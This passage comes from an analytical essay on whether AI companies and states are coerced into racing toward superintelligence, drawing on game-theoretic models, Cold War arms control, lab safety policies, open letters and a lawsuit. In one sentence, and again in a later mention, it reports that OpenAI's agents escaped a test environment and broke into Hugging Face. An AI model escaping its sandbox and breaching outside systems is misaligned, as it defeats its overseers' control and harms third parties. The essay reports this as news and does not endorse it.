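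If A's leaders also believed 20 percent, but B didn't know it, the two sides could end up racing out of mistrust alone. How confident would B have to be that A would refrain? Let p be the chance that it will. If B refrains, it can expect −2.60(1 − p). If it builds, it can expect −1.00p − 1.80(1 − p). Refraining is better if p is greater than 0.80/1.80, or about 44 percent. The general condition is

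p > (1 − q)W/(q|D|).

If the chance of catastrophe were 12 percent, just above the threshold, B would need to be at least 81 percent sure that A would stop for stopping to make sense. If the chance were 50 percent, B would need to be only 11 percent sure. So leaders who have just come to believe that the race is a stag hunt may still have good reason to keep building, but they will find it easier to stop as they come to believe the danger is greater.

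Jervis gives several reasons why it is hard to be confident that others will cooperate. In the stag hunt, a hunter who voices a suspicion that others will leave makes them more suspicious too, and so more likely to leave. In politics, leaders who are content today can change their minds or lose power, and they cannot bind their successors. The danger of misplaced trust also matters. A starving hunter may go after the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his friends. When American officials argued about a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to be wrong. Opponents thought the country was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first.

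### Objections to the model

The most questionable assumption may be that neither side loses anything if neither builds superintelligence. Superintelligence might cure diseases, and one commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who gets it quickly might live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If doing without it is worth −0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the example rises from 10 to 15 percent. The same commenter suggested that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. The threshold is therefore only as reliable as someone's judgment of how a wonderful future compares with no future, and two governments could honestly differ about this by a factor of ten.

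The assumption that both sides are equally likely to win also matters. Suppose one side has an 80 percent chance of winning and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If both race, its expected payoff is 0.95 × (0.80 − 0.20) − 0.45 = 0.12, which is more than the 0 it would get if neither did. This is deadlock, and that side would reject even a limit it could verify perfectly. The post acknowledges that deadlock is possible when the risk is low, but does not change its threshold. This makes a large difference when judging claims of coercion, because a leader who is confident of winning may not want the race to end.

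In the model, a second racer also doesn't make catastrophe more likely, whereas most people who worry about races think that competition makes developers careless. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if A builds alone but higher if B joins. B loses 2.60 if it stays out and nine times the new chance of catastrophe if it joins, so joining is worse once that chance exceeds about 29 percent. If B's entry would add more than about nine percentage points to the risk, B should stay out even though A is building, and its claim that A left it no choice would be false.

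Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a similar point without numbers. The fact that companies and countries are hurrying to build AI doesn't show that hurrying is good for them, just as people playing hard at chess doesn't prove they are in a chess tournament, since the prizes might all be for checkers. Grace imagines cities dragging large wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get theirs in first, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If a city's own horse may be full of soldiers, other cities' haste is a poor reason to hurry. Grace thinks the distinction matters most when racers use the importance of winning to justify serious harm to other people, or to give up on persuading rivals to slow down, because both arguments fail unless racing benefits the racers.

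Several researchers have tried to work out when each side would stop if the other did. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a table that represents the usual view of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match the most competent people at all mental work. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. They then argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and of war, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal the winner's AI or sabotage its data centers. With these changes, a side gets 3 if it races alone, and each side gets 1 if both race.

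Racing alone is now as good as mutual restraint, so greed has fallen to zero. That result is fragile, since a slightly more optimistic view of winning would restore the prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not the numbers. Their other argument seems stronger. A country that races may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless, and so create the race it feared. They decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody can be certain of that. If they are right, a country that claims it was forced to race has to show that its own racing did not persuade its rival to race.

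*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead of the other. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and causes none, but it is slower and less likely to win. Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything and there is little doubt about what building superintelligence requires. By the paper's formulas, each state then races regardless of what the other does if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, in which each would pause if the other did but race if the other raced. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. A smaller prize for winning, or more uncertainty about the technology, lowers the point at which mutual restraint becomes stable.

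Suppose one state is ahead and would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike, and suppose catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best by pausing, whatever the other state does. But the state behind does best by racing, because cutting corners against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from about 12 to 38 percent. It hurries because the leader has slowed down, even though states that are behind often say the leader is forcing them to hurry.

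Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the formulas. A more serious limitation is that a state that "pauses" in this model can still win. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know the harm from a catastrophe, and leave differing beliefs to later work. Those beliefs determined who was forced in the example in which A believed 5 percent and B believed 20 percent.

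Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They find that two countries will tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the risk they see in rushing. When the risk is greater, the countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their basic model assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so it leaves out the possibility that neither does, as did Nicholson's memorandum. This assumption is reasonable for studying how fast countries will go, but it prevents the model from showing whether they would stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding risks that accumulate as more powerful AI spreads to the model could create conditions for cooperation. The models broadly suggest that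 the more a country fears the technology itself, the less it needs a rival's promise to make restraint worthwhile.

### Secret projects

The hardest objection for those who hope for restraint is that a country could promise to stop, carry on in secret and reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable because this kind of "breakout" is too easy.

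In a stag hunt, secrecy makes it harder for honest sides to trust each other. It doesn't give either side a new reason to cheat, because a side that wants to be the only one with superintelligence is not in a stag hunt. If B thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and can't see into A's data centers, it may put the chance that A has really stopped below the 44 percent B needs in order to stop too. B would then have to build even if A had stopped months ago.

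AI may be unusually hard to inspect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but the military and civilian uses of AI are closely mixed and often work the same way. To verify the military uses, inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to be recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by running on distinct hardware.

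That would help with weapons, but perhaps not with superintelligence, which could be dangerous no matter who built it or why. Still, the difficulty of inspection excuses racers less than they tend to claim. A state that says "we would stop, but we could not tell whether they had" should be able to say what inspections it proposed and what it was willing to show its rival. If it refused to open its own facilities, it was also part of the reason its rival could not stop.

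### Offering to stop

Governments don't publish how they rank the possible outcomes, and any government can say that it would stop if its rival did. The practical test is for the government to make a definite offer that states what it will stop, what it wants in return, and how each side can check on the other. If the rival accepts, the government has to do what it said. If the rival turns down fair terms, the rival's own claim to have been forced becomes much harder to believe. The same test applies to companies.

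A state in a prisoner's dilemma might also make such an offer, hoping to cheat once its rival stopped. So the offer is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere state would lose something by making it. Accepting a limit that binds both sides rules out deadlock, but it does not distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, since a state would accept such a limit in either. To tell those two apart, one has to see whether a state that is free to continue stops when its rival does.

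The psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a low-risk way of making offers, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. As Matthew Bunn describes it in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the United States would take a conciliatory step by itself, small enough to reverse safely but large enough to convince the Soviet Union that something had changed. If the Soviet Union responded with a similar step, the United States would take a bigger one; otherwise it could go back to what it had been doing. Osgood wanted governments to announce each step in advance, invite the other side to reciprocate, and keep trying for some time even if the other side did not respond at first.

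In June 1963 President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, announced a halt to American atmospheric nuclear tests. The Soviet Union responded in kind, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty soon followed. Bunn adds that both countries also cut military budgets, production of nuclear weapons material and troops in Central Europe reciprocally. On these matters, each side evidently would hold back if the other did. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and both countries went on to build hundreds more missiles. Kennedy's initiative therefore suggests that both sides disliked fallout and wasted money, but it is weaker evidence that either would have given up the race.

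Small steps reveal little because a state that secretly wants to dominate its rival can safely take them too, if doing so makes the rival relax. The riskier kind of reassurance that Montgomery describes is harder to fake. He thinks it is no easier to offer when defense has the advantage over attack, even though a state could then give something up and still be safe. In that situation, peaceful and aggressive states alike will choose defensive weapons, so a state has to make very large concessions to stand out. He concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only if offensive and defensive forces are easy to tell apart and neither has the advantage.

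He illustrates this with the policies of two Soviet leaders, Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1956 and again in 1960, Khrushchev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by more than a million men. But the Soviet Union was relying more and more on nuclear weapons, and its propaganda was encouraging Americans to overestimate its missiles. An American official could reasonably have wondered whether Khrushchev was becoming more peaceful or only replacing troops with nuclear weapons.

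In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. These included the Oka, one of the Soviet army's most advanced weapons. The following year he announced a cut of half a million troops, without asking for anything in return, and promised to withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. An army needs tanks near the border to invade its neighbors, so removing them was better evidence of Soviet intentions than cutting the same number of soldiers elsewhere would have been. The withdrawal also weakened the Soviet Union's hold on its allies, the kind of risk that Montgomery thinks reassurance normally requires.

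Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, explains differently why some of these signals worked. He examined nine Cold War cases to see whether American officials believed Soviet attempts to reassure them. He argues that they did when Soviet leaders risked their own political position, for example by acting against the interests of the armed forces, and not simply when the signal was expensive. He judges that American officials misread the troop cut of 1956 but correctly assessed those of 1960 and 1988. On this view, a democratic leader who defies a powerful arms industry may be more believable than one who only spends money.

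By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the negotiations failed. Declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not want an agreement, which would make this a case of deadlock. Bowen also thinks the Americans misread the Soviet proposals of May 10. Before the documents were released, people could easily have taken the failure for a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side dared to trust the other. The same mistake is possible whenever talks collapse and both governments say they wanted them to succeed.

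Biological weapons are a rarer case, in which one side did stop. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program anyway. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

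On the face of it, the Soviet Union wanted to be the only country with biological weapons, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and could not claim after 1969 that the United States was forcing it to make them. The best defense of Soviet officials is that they may not have known the Americans had stopped. Some people who worked on the Soviet program later said they had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. If so, they were still acting from fear of an American program that no longer existed. But their government had signed a treaty against the weapons and could have asked for inspections if it suspected the Americans of cheating, although it would then have had to admit inspectors to its own facility at Sverdlovsk.

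Under Nixon, the United States stopped making biological weapons before it had any assurance from the Soviet Union, so by 1969 at least, nobody was forcing it to make them. It could take this risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it kept its independence even though the Soviet Union cheated. A state that expected a cheating rival to conquer or rule it would have a much better reason to insist on inspections before it stopped.

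## AI companies that cite one another

An AI company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers, investors and staff, but its employees can find other work, and it will not be invaded as a disarmed state might be. So when its leaders say that competition leaves them no choice, they tend to add that if they stopped, a less careful developer would take the lead and everyone would be worse off. Two of the leading companies made a version of this argument when they were founded.

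### Companies founded in answer to a rival

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". He and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December. The email became public as an exhibit in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

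Altman considered the possibility that nobody would build advanced AI, but dismissed it in a sentence. Nicholson's memorandum on railways left out the equivalent possibility. Altman also wrote that the project would obviously support all regulation. He did not claim that Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before, had forced anybody to do anything. Google would presumably have preferred to have no competitor.

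Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI about five years later and founded Anthropic in 2021. They reasoned, much as Altman had, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less.

Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but at first kept it for safety research rather than releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began to offer Claude commercially in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Its delay did not prevent a race, which supports the claim that one company's restraint achieves little. But the delay did not ruin Anthropic either. By June 2026 the company was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself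 without human involvement*). A similar delay might do a company much more harm now that models improve faster.

After going on "code red" over ChatGPT, Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. In December 2025, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because of Google's progress. By then each company was reacting to the other, and OpenAI's founders had been reacting to Google from the start. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI as saying that even if one laboratory wants to develop AI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, and "this pushes all to speed up."

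Who moved first depends on where the account begins, as it did with the British and German fleets. It was Google if the account begins in 2014, and OpenAI if it begins with ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic could also have stayed out of the race, which is much easier for a company than for a state with a hostile neighbor. Most of OpenAI's founders at least had no part in creating Google's lead, but Anthropic's founders helped create OpenAI's. Amodei had directed research there while it developed GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT.

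### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their rivals' conduct into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model that could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. A section on "marginal risk" applies if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

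OpenAI attached three conditions. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" while sharing information to prove it. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), stated more bluntly that "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy new laws, and confirmed there that it would also keep using the Preparedness Framework.

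Suppose that safeguards run from 0 to 10, that A and B both require 9, and that C releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 4. If A and B both have OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 5 but not to 4, because each has promised to stay above C. The clause limits how far they can drop, but C, the least careful company, sets that limit.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks if several companies apply it separately. C's model might create a 10 percent chance of disaster. A may judge that loosening its own safeguards would add only half a percentage point, too little to be meaningful. If nine other companies reason the same way, the ten together raise the risk by about five percentage points, and bystanders bear all of it.

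Anthropic changed its policy more thoroughly. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed it to lower those safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, but its main commitments did not depend on what anyone else did.

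Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 because of what it called a "collective action problem". The new version separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer do useful work on safety.

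Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was reacting to a forecast, as American officials were during the supposed missile gap. A forecast can be a good reason to change a policy, but it supports only the claim that rivals may force a company to lower its standards, not that they already have.

The new policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which under the July definition are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

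| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
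| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell how careful it is | No specific promise to delay |

The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor. If five competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be only about 33 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in.

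OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic promises to delay only if it can show that its rivals are careful or far behind. When neither company knows much about its rivals, OpenAI's wording commits it to more. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrows this difference a little with a sentence, added in April, that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This is not a promise to pause, and Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications.

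Clauses like these can also discourage carelessness. A company may hesitate to cut corners if it knows that its rivals will then do the same and cancel its advantage. But this works only if the rivals' clauses are clear enough for the company to predict what they will do.

### Calls to slow down together

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude had come to write more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems, and warns that AI might eventually design and build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If developers could verify one another's restraint, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did so too. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's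 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, no frontier laboratory had explicitly called for a coordinated pause mechanism before.

Anthropic also explained why it would not stop on its own. One laboratory could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion the company thought was missing. Training runs are also easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

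Employees of several companies made a similar argument in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on July 28. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that might follow once AI automates AI research. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

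The signers included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. By the first evening, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He found Musk's AI company conspicuously missing. There were 1,224 signatures when he wrote and more than 1,300 by August 4, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

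Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious. The company said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to set a pace, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government.

The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking on everyone, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording much too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed as widely about whether a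 bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

The letter is unusual among claims of coercion because the signers described a pressure that everyone felt without accusing anyone of applying it. This fits the view that no one in an arms race is a coercer, and it probably helped people from rival companies to sign. It also let them avoid asking how much of the pressure came from their own employers.

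In September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap toward AGI, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps how serious the stakes are. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but believed that Anthropic was trying its best.

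*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. These endorsements made it hard for any of the laboratories to claim that the others were determined to race, though they did not settle what any of them would do next.

### Would it help if one company stopped?

The companies' best argument for continuing is that one company stopping alone would change little and might make matters worse. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligence. Two are careless, and if either succeeds there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The third is careful, and if it succeeds the chance is 10 percent. The overall risk is (20 + 20 + 10)/3, or about 17 percent. If the careful company drops out and the other two carry on as before, the risk rises to 20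 percent.

The careful company's leaders can then say that they are racing to protect bystanders. This is a plea of necessity, not of self-defense, so it can succeed even if the company could easily survive without building superintelligence. But they have to show that their company really is more careful, and the leaders of every company tend to believe that about their own.

Companies that cite one another also have to show that their competition does not make the others more dangerous. Suppose that two careless companies would each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they won, and a careful one would have a 10 percent chance. If the careful company's entry makes the others hurry, raising their risk to 25 percent each, and all three are equally likely to win, the overall risk is (25 + 25 + 10)/3, or 20 percent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. If the others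 hurry any more than that, bystanders are safer without the careful company.

Critics can therefore accept the companies' reasoning and still reject their conclusion. The code reds at Google and OpenAI show that competition makes these companies hurry, but not how much. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded as a safer alternative to another company, and each time the number of companies near the frontier grew.

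A company that stopped alone might also achieve more than Anthropic assumes. Politicians, the public and its rivals' employees would find its warning much harder to dismiss if it gave up billions of dollars because it thought its product might kill everyone. In Bowen's Cold War cases, American officials likewise believed Soviet leaders who had risked their own positions. The effect is hard to predict, and it might fade quickly if the company's staff and customers moved to a rival.

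Another objection is that bystanders have not agreed to let a careful company take risks on their behalf. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient if the patient agrees, but not merely because the surgeon thinks the odds are favorable. The company can answer that bystanders have not agreed to the risks careless companies take either, and that stopping would expose them to a larger risk. That answer is fair only if the company has also done what it can to let bystanders decide, for example by supporting laws that would bind it.

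On some matters the companies are under no pressure to take risks. Mowshowitz thinks they invest far too little in safety research and that shifting resources into it would be in each company's own interest, because customers would buy more from a developer they could trust. If he is right, no company can blame its rivals for that shortfall.

### What the companies want and what they can afford

Hardly any company seems to want its rivals to race, and the companies themselves have called for a common pace. Nadella's boast about making Google dance comes closest to an exception, but Microsoft did not threaten Google with anything if it held back. So none of these companies is a coercer on Nozick's account, even if it has done wrong in other ways.

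It is harder to tell whether each company would race without rivals. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly in the lead implies that it would stop, at least for a while, if nobody else were close. That fits the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and thinks catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good also has a strong reason to prefer that nobody races. But Hubinger was giving his personal view, and Anthropic has not had to keep its promise yet.

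The companies have also shown that they can accept short delays without falling far behind. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The Trump administration made Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both companies were still near the front of the race afterwards. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their progress at any time.

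These pauses lasted weeks, and a stop of a year or two might be ruinous for a company that depends on investors. Google is better placed because it earns large profits from search and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to keep up, although OpenAI put off its sale for the year while it worked on safety. Wanting to sell shares at a high price is understandable, but it is a weak excuse for endangering bystanders. A company may have no acceptable way to leave the race and still be free to skip a release, as with the next few battleships in 1912.

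### Offers and refusals

OpenAI made the earliest offer to stop. In its charter, as Felstead quotes it, the company worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Felstead notes that the company did not define what kind of project it meant or how close the project had to be. OpenAI can therefore always say that no rival qualifies.

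Anthropic's offer in June was also incomplete. The company recognized that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but left all three open. It wrote only that it "expected" to pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* called the offer "short on specifics". Rivals had no terms to accept or refuse, so the offer cannot show which companies would rather race.

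Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. They did not consider it a substitute for laws, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their proposal is a good opportunity for a company to show that it is racing only because of others. The company could publish the limits it would accept, name the inspectors it would admit, and invite its rivals to respond.

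By December Amodei was making more specific proposals, though he addressed them to the government and not his rivals. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes a report by Axios, describes his plan for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles that include a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

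David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The suspicion is generally reasonable, because a large company can pay for audits that a newcomer cannot afford. It also means that a company's support for limits may prove less than a state's. A state that accepts a limit on itself and its rival gives up the chance to win, whereas a leading company might accept one because it locks in its lead. Whether Amodei's plan would protect the leaders in this way depends on details such as which companies it covers. A pause that delays the leaders' next models would at least give slower companies time to catch up.

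Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than a public statement, since it usually costs money and often takes place out of sight. Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Altman had promised in his 2015 email to support all regulation. A company may have a good reason to oppose a particular bill, and audits don't limit how fast it develops AI. But audits would help rivals check on one another, and the difficulty of checking is one of the main reasons the companies give for not slowing down. A company that fights audits therefore helps preserve the difficulty it uses as an excuse.

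### One government and the antitrust laws

Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, the American companies have a government that can bind them all. Congress could pass a single law giving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the assurance about one another that Kant thought parties without a common law lack. The suspensions of 2026 show that the executive branch can already stop particular models. The companies are therefore not in a state of nature with one another, and "our rivals would not stop" is a good excuse only while they are doing what they can to get a common rule.

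The government may refuse to set a limit. The Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules, mainly because of China. A company that sincerely asked for a limit and did not get one has a better excuse than a company that never asked, but it still has to justify what it does in the meantime.

The law also makes it risky for the companies to agree on a limit themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits agreements between competitors "in restraint of trade". Courts treat the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that enforcers could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, a standard example of what the act forbids. Even OpenAI's promise to assist a rival might break the law, since the rival would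 have to agree to the assistance. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust law as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown.

In this one respect, the government does make the kind of conditional threat that Nozick required, because it threatens to penalize companies if they agree with one another to hold back. But it is not threatening them to make them build AI. Each company can still slow down by itself, publish the terms on which it would go further, and ask for legislation. Competitors may ask for it jointly, since American courts have long protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims.

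Felstead also describes ways to remove the antitrust obstacle. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes it easier for competitors to do research together but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. The process is slow and onerous, but a company that blames antitrust law for the lack of an agreement has a much stronger case if it has submitted a proposal.

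### The bystanders' lawsuit

People outside the race can sue these companies, whereas the neighbors of warring states in Kant's argument had no way to take those states to court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They complained that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

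The plaintiffs relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs listed five practices they considered unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on these claims and no defendant had responded.

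The complaint closely resembles that of C, the unarmed country between two racers. The plaintiffs are not building AI, so none of the companies can reply that the plaintiffs are doing the same thing. Suing five companies together also weakened the usual defense that stopping would hand the lead to a rival, because a court order against all five would stop the most obvious rivals too. The companies could obey such an order without fear of antitrust law, since it would not be an agreement between competitors.

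The plaintiffs quoted the executives' warnings. Someone who says rivals forced them to do something dangerous has admitted that it was dangerous, and a plaintiff can use that admission without accepting the excuse. This may make executives more guarded, which would be a loss to the public if their warnings are sincere.

The suit may fail for reasons that have little to do with who is forcing whom. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Someone who fears a catastrophe that has not happened may find that difficult, even if the fear is well founded. A judge may also think that a legislature should decide whether to freeze an industry.

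The companies' response could still be informative, because a company that has called for a common limit could tell the court which limits it would accept if they also bound the other four. It could do so without accepting a total freeze or agreeing that it broke the law. However, an order would not reach developers outside the United States, so even a company willing to accept one could still object that Chinese developers would not be bound by it.

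## The United States and China in AI

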